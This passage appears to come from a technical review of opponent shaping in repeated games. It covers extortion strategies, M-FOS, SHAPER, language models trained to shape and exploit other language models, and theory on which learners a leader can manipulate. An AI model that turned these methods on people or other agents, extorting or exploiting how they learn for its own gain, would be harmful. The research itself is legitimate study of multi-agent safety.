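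*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reduces the idea to a small change in ordinary training. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average play in that situation. Standard policy-gradient learning makes an action more likely in proportion to its advantage $A^1_t$. Advantage Alignment replaces this with

$$A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{\,t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t,$$

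where $A^2_t$ is the opponent's advantage, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The sum in brackets records how well things have gone for the agent lately. If they have gone well, the extra term favours actions that benefit the opponent. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the opponent. An agent whose partner has just defected has a poor recent record, so the term discourages cooperation, and the policy that emerges in the prisoner's dilemma closely resembles tit-for-tat.

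Researchers have taken Advantage Alignment further than any other method in this family in 2025 and 2026. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) uses it to train language models to cooperate and resist exploitation, citing its record in complex settings and its low computational demands. In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) apply it to a simulated economy in which companies decide how much to spend on limiting climate change and investors decide which companies to fund. They say LOLA scales poorly beyond simple games.

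At the simulation's default settings, self-interest and the common good hardly conflicted. The researchers made spending on the climate 70 times as effective, which created a real dilemma. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment finished with the greatest total wealth. They reached the same final climate risk as conventionally trained agents while spending less on the climate. Training every agent on the sum of all rewards failed with more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still worked with up to ten agents.

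It is uncertain how much of this success comes from shaping. Duque and colleagues point out that early in training, an agent's estimates of its future reward lag behind its improving play, so its estimated advantages are positive on average. The sum in brackets is then positive too, and the rule pushes every agent to favour the others, much as training on summed rewards would. The effect fades as the estimates catch up, but by then the agents have avoided an early slide into selfish play. This side effect is useful, but it is closer to temporary altruism than to influence over what another agent learns.

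The companies in that study also share one set of parameters, the investors share another, and a central process with access to everyone's advantages trains them all. An agent facing unfamiliar agents would need its own estimate of their objectives, much as a LOLA agent needed its opponent's weights.

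## One shaper against a naive learner, and two shapers against each other

A LOLA agent looks one learning step ahead. An agent that plans for everything its opponent will learn can gain far more, at least against a naive learner. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma it can do this through extortion, making cooperation the other player's best response while keeping the larger share of the gains. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that many simple policies can enforce an unfair split, which game theorists had generally assumed was impossible.

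### How extortion works

Press and Dyson's example uses the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 from Axelrod's tournament. The extorter remembers only the previous round. In the table, a player's "gain" is its payoff minus the 1 point that mutual defection gives.

| Previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates next | Change from its last move | Extorter's gain minus three times the other's |
|---|---|---|---|
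| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −4/26 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 | −13/26 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only the other cooperated | 7/26 | +7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third column counts a cooperative move as 1 and a defection as 0. Over a long game, the share of rounds in which the extorter cooperates settles down, so these changes must average out to zero. Each entry in the last column is 26 times its neighbour in the third, so the last column averages zero as well. If $s_X$ and $s_Y$ are the average payoffs of the extorter and the other player, this means

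$$s_X - 1 = 3\,(s_Y - 1).$$

This argument doesn't use the other player's policy, so the equation holds whatever that player does. Press and Dyson derived it differently, using the determinant of a matrix, and also proved that a longer memory would not help the other player avoid this constraint.

The victim therefore gets a quarter of whatever the pair earns above mutual defection. It does best by cooperating in every round, because that maximizes the total. The extorter then defects in 4 rounds out of 11 and averages about 3.73, while the victim averages about 1.91. Two players who always cooperated would get 3 each.

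As the extortion factor rises above 3, the extorter's best score approaches 13/3 (about 4.33) and the victim's falls towards 1, where the victim gains nothing by cooperating. The leader's Stackelberg value in this game is also 13/3, because a follower can always secure 1 by defecting throughout, and the leader cannot average more than 13/3 if the follower gets at least 1.

A naive learner gives in to the extorter because each small concession raises its own expected payoff. Suppose it currently defects in every round, so that both players get 1, and then cooperates once. It loses 1 point in that round. The extorter responds by cooperating with probability 7/26, and once it starts, it does so for two rounds on average. The learner, which has gone back to defecting, earns 4 extra points in each of those rounds. Its expected gain is about 2.15 points against a loss of 1, so learning pushes it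 towards cooperation. The extorter's net gain is three times as large, but a naive learner considers only its own payoff.

Press and Dyson checked this by simulation with an extortion factor of 5. They let the victim improve its policy in small steps, and tried ten versions that varied how easily each part of the policy could change. In every version the victim ended up cooperating fully, with scores of 3.94 for the extorter and 1.59 for the victim. They did not prove that a path of small improvements to full cooperation always exists.

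A victim that understands the extorter might change its policy can also refuse to cooperate, accepting a loss for both sides while it holds out for a fairer split, like the responder in Hutter's ultimatum game. This works only if the extorter is paying attention. If the extorter has fixed its policy and "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, refusing lowers the victim's payoff and gains it nothing.

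### Treating the opponent's learning as an environment

Press and Dyson derived their policies by hand. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* introduced M-FOS, a method that learned such policies, as well as others that are worse for the victim. M-FOS turns shaping into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem by changing what counts as a step.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions in an environment that responds to them, and learns to maximize its total reward over an episode. For an M-FOS agent, one step is an entire repeated game. Its action is the choice of a policy for that game, and its reward is the game's payoff. Between one step and the next, the other player updates its own policy. An episode for the shaper lasts 100 such games, so it spans 100 updates by the other player. The shaper maximizes

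$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{100} V^1(\theta^1_t, \theta^2_t)\right],$$

where $\theta^2_{t+1}$ is whatever the other player's learning rule produces from the current pair of policies. The other player then starts afresh, and the shaper tries again.

The shaper can treat the opponent's learning as the way its environment changes in response to its actions. Standard methods can handle this without a formula for the learning rule, second derivatives or the opponent's payoffs. The shaper can also plan much further ahead than LOLA, accepting a loss now for a more cooperative opponent thirty updates later. In the small games, however, the shaper could see the opponent's current policy.

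The prisoner's dilemma in these experiments had payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14, which is worse than the learner would have done by defecting in every round. No fixed extortion policy can push a best-responding player below that level. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortion-like policy and plain defection, exploiting the learner's cooperation and restoring it before it collapsed.

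The switching works because gradient steps are slow. When the researchers replaced the naive learner with an opponent that could see M-FOS's next policy and compute its best response, M-FOS averaged −0.71, and its policy closely matched Press and Dyson's extortion strategy. M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, which confirmed Foerster and colleagues' suspicion that a wider search would find a way to exploit it.

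In chicken, the result depended on which agent committed first. LOLA tends to go straight after a single update, so M-FOS, which started from a random policy, had to swerve and scored −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87. When M-FOS could choose its opening policy, it averaged 0.5 and LOLA averaged −1.5.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) simplifies M-FOS into SHAPER. M-FOS uses one network to play the game and another to steer the first between games. SHAPER is a single recurrent network that carries its memory from one game to the next and clears it only when a new opponent arrives. Its memory therefore covers both the opponent's recent moves, which it needs to retaliate, and how the opponent has changed over many games, which it needs to shape the opponent.

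In the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER averaged −0.1 while the naive learner it played averaged −2.8. The learner's score was close to the worst possible because it cooperated almost constantly while SHAPER almost constantly defected. Khan and colleagues also tried an opponent that stopped learning after two games. SHAPER adapted and exploited the frozen policy, averaging −0.8, while a version without memory between games averaged −1.25.

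Shaping helped both sides in a larger game, where agents walk around a grid collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens. When two agents meet, the mix of tokens each one holds determines its odds of cooperating. Two naive learners earned 5.56 each per episode. With SHAPER as the partner, the naive learner earned 21.49 and SHAPER 22.44. Early on, SHAPER picked up nearly all the tokens, especially the "defect" ones, and left its partner mostly "cooperate" tokens. The partner then earned some reward by cooperating and learned to cooperate more. This differs from extortion because SHAPER influenced its partner more by changing which actions were available than by rewarding or punishing them.

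### A language model as the shaper

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tested whether one language model could shape another in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, an open model with about two billion parameters, and the researchers trained a small set of added weights for each. A model played by producing a single token, such as C or D, and was penalized for any other output.

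The ShapeLLM method organizes play into trials of five parallel games, each divided into five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after every episode to raise its score per episode. The shaper updates its weights only at the end of the trial, to raise its total score over all five episodes. The shaper's prompt contains the rules, the last round's moves and a running count of how often each outcome has occurred since the trial began. The opponent's prompt contains only the rules and the last round's moves, so the opponent has no record of how the shaper's play has changed.

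The researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds, or ten for some of the games between two naive learners. After training, each pair played 100 games of 20 rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
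| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator was 4, and the other payoffs were 3, 1 and 0 as before. A leader facing a best responder could average at most about 3.67, so the shaper's 3.96 exceeded the Stackelberg value. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and finally let it fall almost to zero. This took longer when the opponent started out less cooperative, but the shaper ended with at least 3.95 against all three kinds of opponent tested.

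An opponent that earns 0.10 could get at least 1 by defecting, but it did not learn to, probably because it had stopped exploring. A model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defection, so it collects little evidence that defection earns more. A side experiment supports this explanation. When the researchers reversed the order in which the prompt listed the actions, the models began by cooperating with each other in about 99 percent of rounds, and in some runs neither changed until the researchers added a bonus for varying moves. If this explanation is right, part of the shaper's success comes from a weakness in how small language models learn, and it might be harder to keep an opponent's payoff this low if the opponent kept experimenting.

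The prompt's wording also affected the results. When the prompt presented the payoffs as a table, the shaper's average in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 3.50 and the opponent's rose to 0.53.

The shaper sees more than its opponent does, so Garcia Segura and colleagues tested whether the extra information alone was enough to give it an advantage. They trained two naive learners and gave one of them a running count of outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both still got 1.00, and in matching pennies both stayed near zero. In chicken, the better-informed player won 2.60 to 1.38, but this depended on how the models happened to play at the start. When the researchers changed the letters that stood for the other player's actions, which altered its opening behaviour, the better-informed player lost every time, 1.00 to 3.00.

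This control rules out one explanation, but it doesn't separate the value of the shaper's longer record from that of its longer horizon. The shaper kept its counts through the whole trial and aimed for a high total across it, whereas the informed learner reset its counts to zero after each episode and aimed for a high score in each one.

*Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of shaping more cleanly. The researchers had a program search for a learning rule that maximizes an agent's lifetime payoff. The resulting agent, DUOS, observes only its own payoffs and both players' moves. After 50 games of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating with DUOS in 92.9 percent of rounds, while DUOS was cooperating in 16.4 percent. When the researchers replayed the matches with DUOS frozen from the start at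 its final policy, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 percent of rounds. The naive learner's high rate of cooperation therefore came from the way DUOS changed its policy over time, not from the final policy alone.

In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which either can catch alone. In ShapeLLM's version, each hunter got 4 if both hunted the stag and 1 if both hunted hares. If they chose differently, the one who hunted a hare got 3 and the other got nothing. Hunting the stag together is better for both, but it is risky if the other might not come. Two naive learners settled on hares in 90 percent of runs. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting the stag. The shaper got no reward for the other player's success, but it led its partner to the stag because that outcome was also best for itself.

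Changing the shaper's reward has a similar effect in the prisoner's dilemma. When the shaper received 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, all runs ended in cooperation, and the opponent got 2.86, compared with 1.00 when two naive learners played. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs worked less well, because the shaper's best policy was then to cooperate while the other defected. The opponent was the same kind of learner with the same limited view in each experiment, so whether it gained or lost from being shaped depended on the shaper's goals.

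### When both players extort

A successful shaper may end up facing others like it. When two copies of Press and Dyson's extorter play each other, each enforces a threefold gain for itself over the other, and the only pair of scores that satisfies both conditions is 1 each, the payoff for mutual defection. According to *The Art of War*, Adami and Hintze found that policies of Press and Dyson's type are generally unstable in an evolving population, and succeed only if players can identify their opponents and adjust to them. Their paper, *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn’t everything* (2012), adds that the advantage of recognizing opponents is short-lived, because those opponents evolve to counter it.

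Extorters that learn can do better. A learner facing an extortionate policy still gets a quarter of any gain above mutual defection, even if it is also trying to extort. Each of the two extorters therefore has a reason to cooperate a little more. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, by Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, builds a theory of cooperation on this effect, using the prisoner's dilemma and policies small enough that payoffs can be calculated exactly.

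They first trained a shaper against naive learners, and it learned to extort them even if it had started out defecting in every round. They then trained two of these extorting shapers against each other, and both moved to cooperation. Finally, they trained shapers in groups. A group with both shapers and naive learners reached cooperation, while a group of only shapers stayed in mutual defection.

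Shapers move each other away from extortion, but according to Meulemans and colleagues they reach full cooperation only if naive learners are present for them to exploit. A shaper learns by watching how an opponent changes from game to game. Naive learners update often, so a shaper can see that defecting teaches them to defect and that reciprocating teaches them to cooperate. Shapers update only after a long series of games. Another shaper that always defects therefore shows no sign of learning within the series, and the first shaper gets no evidence that a different policy might have changed it. Naive learners push shapers from defection to extortion, and other shapers then push them from extortion to cooperation.

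The theory also explains some earlier results. M-FOS agents learned to cooperate with copies of themselves, averaging −1.01, after training against naive learners that were gradually replaced with copies. LOLA pairs cooperate because each agent simulates shaping a naive learner that starts from the other agent's policy and stays close to it. When Meulemans and colleagues made LOLA look many steps ahead, the simulated learner drifted away from the real opponent, and both agents went back to trying to extort each other.

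In Lee and colleagues' tournament, several methods played against copies of themselves. M-FOS and SHAPER had trained only on naive learners, and M-FOS had almost the lowest score in the prisoner's dilemma. In chicken, SHAPER scored lowest and M-FOS second lowest, and both had learned to go straight and wait for the other to swerve. DUOS, which played 40 percent of its training matches against itself, cooperated with its copy in 99.8 percent of the final rounds. This result supports Meulemans and colleagues' theory less than it seems to, because DUOS earned the average of the two players' payoffs in those training matches, so that part of its training rewarded it for helping its copy.

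Meulemans and colleagues moved from small tables to neural networks that read a long record of past games. A naive learner updates from many parallel games at once, so one action in one game barely affects the learner, but that effect reaches every game that follows. Their training rule, COALA-PG, therefore credits each action with later payoffs across all the parallel games. Networks trained with this rule in a mixed group extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other, without being told which kind of opponent they faced. The same networks trained with M-FOS's rule, which gives too much weight to the current game, all ended up defecting.

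Another experiment used a game in which two players pick apples that grow only if somebody cleans a river. The trained agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other methods, because the river was cleaner and the players attacked each other less.

### Learning within a single game

Mixed groups of this sort still need a designer to decide which agents are fast, naive learners and which are slow shapers. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) drops that division and relies on in-context learning, a network's ability to adapt to its input so far while its weights stay fixed.

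Their agents were small recurrent networks that played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma and could remember the whole game so far. Each agent played half of its training games against another learning network and half against a fixed policy whose five probabilities of cooperating were drawn at random. It had to infer from play alone which kind of opponent it faced. The researchers used two training methods. One was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in which each agent maximized its own payoff and treated the others as part of the environment. In the other, which the researchers devised, a network learned to predict the moves and payoffs of a game and then favoured the moves that it predicted would lead to high payoffs.

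With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other. They ended in mutual defection instead if the researchers either told each agent at the start of a game which opponent it had, or removed the random opponents and trained the agents only against each other. Facing varied, unidentified opponents forces an agent to learn to infer how its opponent plays and adjust during the game. Without that pressure, the agents never learned to adjust, so their opponents had no adaptation to shape.

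Weis and colleagues then studied the process one step at a time. They first trained an agent against random policies only, and it learned to find a good response to each policy within a single game. Next they froze its weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned extortion. It mixed defection and reciprocation in proportions that led the frozen agent to adapt towards cooperation, and it kept more than half the proceeds. Finally, they trained two of these extorters against each other. Both became more cooperative, first within each game and then, as their weights changed, from one game to the next.

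An agent that adapts within a game is thus a naive learner on a short timescale, even if it shapes others over the long run through changes in its weights. The experiment suggests that its vulnerability to extortion as a short-run learner also allows cooperation to develop. If the agents had been impossible to extort, they would have had no reason to move away from defection.

The evidence is weaker for A2C than for the new method. Its extorter earned about 1.25 per round against a frozen agent, compared with 0.9 for the other method's extorter and 1 for mutual cooperation. But its play was irregular and looked more like a strategy specific to that agent than like Press and Dyson's extortion. When two A2C extorters trained against each other, they moved towards cooperation at first, but with some random seeds they later returned to defection. Weis and colleagues attribute this to unstable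 training. In the full mixture of opponents, cooperation held with both methods.

### What small games and small models leave open

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a single, obvious move, but in richer settings an agent has to discover what counts as cooperating, and apparent shaping may be something simpler. Khan and colleagues found that a well-practised agent in the Coin Game could stop a beginner from learning by reaching all the coins first. They therefore recommend checking whether the opponent can still learn when its partner is a skilled agent that does no shaping. They also found that an agent can often tell from the positions of the players and coins who has just defected, so a simple agent without memory did about as well as SHAPER in the Coin Game. In Lee and colleagues' version of the game, DUOS ended up with what was in effect an ordinary learning rule and did not shape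 its opponent. Success in the Coin Game is therefore weak evidence that an agent can shape others in more complicated environments.

Most of these shapers also learned in a way that would be hard to repeat outside a simulation. M-FOS and SHAPER face a fresh opponent in each training episode and shape it throughout its learning. Nobody can restart a person, a company or a competitor's model thousands of times to find out which sequence of rewards works best. An agent could practise on simulated learners, but its success would then depend on how closely they resembled the real one. ShapeLLM avoided the restarts by training its two models together, but it tested each shaper against the opponent it had trained with, so the results are weak evidence of how a shaper would do against an unfamiliar opponent. Khan and colleagues did test SHAPER on new opponents, although these were naive learners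 of the same design as those in training.

Garcia Segura and colleagues acknowledge that using a single small model is a limitation, and they leave open whether larger models would be better at shaping or harder to shape. Their players also could not talk. Language models that can make promises, threats or offers have more ways to influence each other than players who can only choose between two letters, but their messages also give the other side more evidence of the attempt.

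Larger models may not always be better at this kind of play. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) reports on language models in a game between a seeker and a hider, playing against a program that models how another agent learns. A 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored −4.9 as seeker and −11.1 as hider, while a 72-billion-parameter version scored −13.0 and −16.1. Asking models for more reasoning effort did not consistently improve results. The comparisons differ in prompts and computing budgets, so they cannot show that size hurts performance, and none of the models had received ShapeLLM-style training.

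Weis and colleagues expect their mechanism to carry over to large language models, because those models also learn in context and train on varied material. Their networks had a memory of 128 numbers and were trained on one game. Researchers still need to test whether a language model adapts to its partners consistently enough for another agent to extort it, and whether two such models would then drift towards cooperation. If language models do adapt this way, fixed weights would not be enough to protect a deployed model from shaping, because an opponent could influence its behaviour within a single conversation.

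## Which learners a leader can exploit

ShapeLLM and similar experiments showed that a shaper can take more than the Stackelberg value from a particular opponent, but not which features of an opponent allow it. Theorists have answered a version of that question by assuming only that the follower's learning rule meets a given regret guarantee, then working out the most a leader could earn against any such follower over a long repeated game.

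### Regret

A learner's regret is the amount it would have gained by playing its best single action throughout, with the leader's moves left as they were. After $T$ rounds in which the leader played $a_1,\dots,a_T$ and the learner $b_1,\dots,b_T$, it is

$$\max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_2(a_t,b) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} u_2(a_t,b_t).$$

A learner is called no-regret if its regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game gets longer, whatever the leader does. It may still do badly, because regret compares its payoff only with that of the best single action.

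Always playing the action with the highest total payoff so far can fail. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) gives an example with two actions, where in each round the action the learner is about to choose has payoff 0 and the other has payoff 1. The learner gets nothing, although always playing either one of the actions would have averaged about half a point per round. An adversary can do the same to any learner that doesn't randomize. Exponential weights, a standard randomized rule, plays each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's total payoff so far. With $k$ actions, payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable learning rate, its expected regret per round over $T$ rounds is at most $2\sqrt{\ln k/T}$, which is 0.017 for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

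Regret is calculated with the leader's moves held fixed, even if those moves were reactions to the learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a no-regret learner that chooses between single moves therefore ends up defecting against everyone, even tit-for-tat. ShapeLLM's opponent kept cooperating with a defector, so it was not a no-regret learner. The theory concerns more careful learners, some of which a leader can still exploit.

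### What steady play earns

A leader can always get close to its Stackelberg value against a no-regret learner. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves this with a simple strategy in which the leader plays nearly the same mixture in every round. Because the mixture barely changes, a no-regret learner must settle on a best response to it.

The leader shifts its best commitment slightly, as in Conitzer's 49 percent example, so that every response except the desired one lowers the learner's payoff by at least a fixed amount. A learner with vanishing regret can therefore choose those other responses in only a vanishing share of rounds. The proof assumes that the learner has no action for which some mixture of its other actions does at least as well against every leader action.

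In the two-by-two game of the first section, the leader's best commitment was to play top half the time, which gave it an average payoff of 3.5. Suppose the follower learns by exponential weights for 10,000 rounds, so that its total regret is at most about 167. If the leader plays top 40 percent of the time, left gives the follower 0.2 less than right in expectation. The follower can then play left about 830 times at most, and the leader averages at least 3.23. If the leader plays top 49 percent of the time, the difference is only 0.02, and the regret bound no longer rules out the follower playing left in most rounds. Over a million rounds, the leader can move closer to one half, and playing top 46 percent of the time guarantees it an average of about 3.42.

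Against a learner, then, a leader needs no contract or public announcement to make its commitment credible. Repetition is enough.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Deng and colleagues found that a leader can't do better than this against any no-regret learner if the two payoffs always add up to the same constant or if the learner has only two actions. So 3.5 is the most the leader can get in the two-by-two game. In other games, where the learner has at least three actions, whether the leader can do better depends on how the learner learns.

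Many standard learning rules are mean-based, a term that *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced. A mean-based learner almost never plays an action whose total past payoff is far below the best action's. If the gap exceeds $\gamma T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds, the learner plays that action with probability at most $\gamma$, which shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Exponential weights is mean-based. Mean-based learners compare actions by their total payoff over the whole history, so old payoffs count as much as recent ones.

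Deng and colleagues constructed a game that turns this long memory against the learner, and Hartline works through it in his review. Each cell gives the leader's payoff, then the learner's, and $e$ is a small positive number. (In the 2019 paper the rows are Top and Bottom, and $e$ is $\sqrt{\gamma}$.)

| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, $e$ | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

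The leader wants to play down while the learner plays right, but no fixed mixture achieves this profitably. If the leader plays up with probability $p$ below one half, the learner's best response is mid, and the leader gets −2. If $p$ lies between one half and $1/(1+e)$, the best response is right, and the leader gets $2-4p$, which is at most 0. For higher $p$, the learner plays left and the leader gets 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

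Now suppose the leader plays up for the first 500 of 1,000 rounds and down for the rest, with $e = 0.1$. For simplicity, suppose also that the learner always plays the action with the best record so far.

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader's total | Learner's total | Records of Left, Mid, Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Up | Left | 0 | 50 | 50, −500, 0 |
| 501–550 | Down | Left | 0 | −50 | 0, −450, 0 |
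| 551–1,000 | Down | Right | 900 | 0 | −450, 0, 0 |

The leader earns 0.9 a round, approaching 1 as $e$ shrinks. Mid would stop the leader, since against down it gives the learner 1 and the leader −2. But mid did so badly in the first 500 rounds that its total payoff only catches up with right's when the game ends. A true mean-based learner switches between actions more gradually, so the leader loses some rounds, but their share of the game vanishes as the game gets longer. The same plan works against every mean-based rule, so the leader doesn't need to know which one the learner uses.

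The learner earned 0 in total, and the best single action would also have earned 0. Its ordinary regret is therefore 0, so checking only that regret would not reveal a problem.

Hartline calls a learning rule "manipulable" if some game and some strategy let a leader earn more than the Stackelberg value by an amount per round that does not vanish. "Exploitable" is a safer word, because the definition refers only to the leader's gain, not to deception, intention or harm. In this game, the learner's total is 0, which it would also have earned by playing right throughout against a leader committed to an even mixture.

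### Why a learner without swap regret escapes

Swap regret sets a higher standard. Instead of comparing the learner's play with one action for the whole game, it sorts the rounds by what the learner did, and asks for each group what the best replacement would have been:

$$\max_{f} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[u_2(a_t, f(b_t)) - u_2(a_t,b_t)\big],$$

where $f$ replaces each action with any action, possibly the same one. In the example, the learner played right in 450 rounds, and in all of them the leader played down. Swapping right for mid would have earned 1 more each time. The learner's ordinary regret is 0, but its swap regret is 450, or 0.45 a round.

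Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour found a way to turn any no-regret rule into one with no swap regret. As Hartline presents it, the learner runs one copy of the rule for each action. The copy for "right" learns mainly from the rounds in which the learner plays right. Each copy recommends probabilities for the actions, and the learner combines them so that its chance of consulting the copy for an action equals its chance of playing that action. The swap regret is then at most the number of actions times the regret of a single copy.

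The leader's plan fails against this learner. When the learner switches to right in round 551, its copy for right has almost no record, so the 500 old rounds don't affect that copy's recommendations. The leader is now playing down, which gives the learner 1 for mid and 0 for right, so the copy soon recommends mid. The leader then gets −2 a round instead of 2.

Deng and colleagues proved that no plan would work much better. Their proof groups the rounds by the learner's action. Take all rounds in which the learner played some action $b$, and let $\alpha^b$ be the leader's average mixture over those rounds. There are two possibilities:

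- If $b$ is a best response to $\alpha^b$, the pair is one that the leader could have obtained by committing to $\alpha^b$. The leader's average over those rounds is then at most the Stackelberg value, by definition.
- If $b$ is not a best response to $\alpha^b$, the learner would have gained by swapping $b$ for something better, and its swap regret grows with the number of such rounds. A learner without swap regret can have only a vanishing share of them.

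Averaged over the whole game, the leader therefore earns at most the Stackelberg value plus an amount that shrinks to zero as the game gets longer. In the example, the rounds with left pass this test, because the leader played up and down in a ratio of 500 to 50, at which left and right are equally good for the learner. The rounds with right fail it, and the leader made all of its profit in them.

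The proof also explains the exception for learners with two actions. Such a learner can replace both actions with the first, replace both with the second, or swap them. The gain from swapping is the sum of the gains from the two replacements, so a learner with no ordinary regret has no swap regret either.

Later work showed that, in ordinary games with a finite table of payoffs, the learners that no leader can exploit are exactly those with vanishing swap regret. Any other learner can be exploited by some leader in some game. But vanishing swap regret only prevents the leader from getting more than its Stackelberg value, and the outcome that gives the leader that value can still be bad for the learner, as it is for the extorter's victim in the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

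### A seller and a learning buyer

Braverman and colleagues found the first result of this kind in an auction. A seller offers one item per round to one buyer, whose value for it varies at random. In their example, the item is worth 1/4 to the buyer in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the remaining quarter, so its average value is 1/2. No fixed price earns the seller more than 1/4 a round on average, which is the Stackelberg value here.

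The buyer can bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at a price the seller sets. For the first half of the game the price is 0. For the second half it is 1. The buyer is mean-based and keeps a separate record for each value the item may have:

- When the item is worth 1, bidding 1 never loses money, so the buyer always bids 1.
- When it is worth 1/2, the buyer gains 1/2 each time in the first half and loses 1/2 each time in the second. The record for bidding 1 stays positive until the very end, so it keeps bidding.
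- When it is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 each time and then loses 3/4. The record reaches zero two-thirds of the way through, and the buyer stops.

The seller collects 1 in every round between $T/2$ and $2T/3$, then in half of the remaining rounds. The total is $T/6 + T/6 = T/3$, compared with $T/4$ at a fixed price.

The seller can get as close as it likes to $T/2$, the item's full worth to the buyer, by offering more possible bids and timing the free and overpriced periods for each. The buyer is left with almost nothing. The same scheme works for any distribution of values, so the seller doesn't need to know it. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended full extraction from one mean-based buyer to several.

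The buyer's behavior looks foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. Braverman and colleagues point out that a buyer in the middle of the game can't tell whether the high prices are the new norm or an anomaly. They also cite a study by Nekipelov and colleagues, which found that most advertisers' bids on Microsoft's Bing search engine were consistent with no-regret learning.

A buyer that never bids more than the item is worth to it avoids part of the loss. In the example, a seller who starts with a high minimum bid and lowers it later still earns $7T/24$, or about 0.29 a round. A buyer avoids the whole loss if it also has no regret about not bidding as it does when the item is worth less to it. When the item is worth 1/2, this buyer would notice that it does better by copying its own behaviour at 1/4 and stopping two-thirds of the way through. Braverman and colleagues proved that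 a seller facing such a buyer can earn no more than it would by charging the best fixed price.

### How much protection the follower gets

In both settings, the follower's learning rule protects it from exploitation. The theorems assume a leader that plans over the whole game and takes as much as it can, so the follower doesn't have to recognize the leader, detect the attempt or count on the leader's restraint. The guarantee is therefore strong, but it makes whoever chooses the follower's learning rule responsible for the protection. Hartline observes that many online marketplaces offer algorithms to their own participants. A marketplace that sets the rules of an auction and also supplies the bidders' software would be choosing how well protected the bidders are against the marketplace itself.

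A rule that protects a follower can also give the other player a reason to abandon its own safe rule and lead. In *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?*, Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) found that when both players use rules without swap regret, at least one can do substantially better by switching to its Stackelberg strategy in almost all games that have no pure-strategy Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

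The condition is also too weak for games with hidden information, such as auctions with private values or poker. A policy in such a game specifies what to do for each piece of private information a player might hold, and the record of play may not show which policies the learner was following. Suppose a bidder has one of two values and bids high half the time with either. It could be mixing "always high" with "always low", or "high only with the first value" with "high only with the second". These mixtures contain different policies to swap, so they can give different amounts of regret.

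*Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proved that a learner in such games needs at least low "linear" swap regret, which allows only certain kinds of swap, to hold the leader to the Stackelberg value. In *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2025) showed that low "profile" swap regret is both necessary and sufficient. To calculate it, they consider every way of splitting the record of play into pairs of policies and use the split that gives the learner the least regret. They also designed efficient learning algorithms that meet this condition. However, measuring how much profile swap regret a learner incurred in a given record of play is NP-hard, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP.

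Even where the theorems apply, a learner may go unprotected for many rounds. Hartline gives a game in which the learner earns a tiny amount $\epsilon$ by playing right when the leader plays up, and 0 otherwise. The leader earns 1 if it plays up and the learner plays left, and 0 otherwise. The game's Stackelberg value is 0, because a best-responding learner plays right. But a learner loses so little by playing left that it is slow to stop. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, and exponential weights tuned for 10,000 rounds and payoffs up to 1, the learner would still play left about 40 percent of the time on average, and the leader would earn about 0.4 a round. Because this learner has only two actions, it has no swap regret in the long run, but 10,000 rounds are too few for that to protect it. A leader may do best where its gain barely reduces the follower's payoff.

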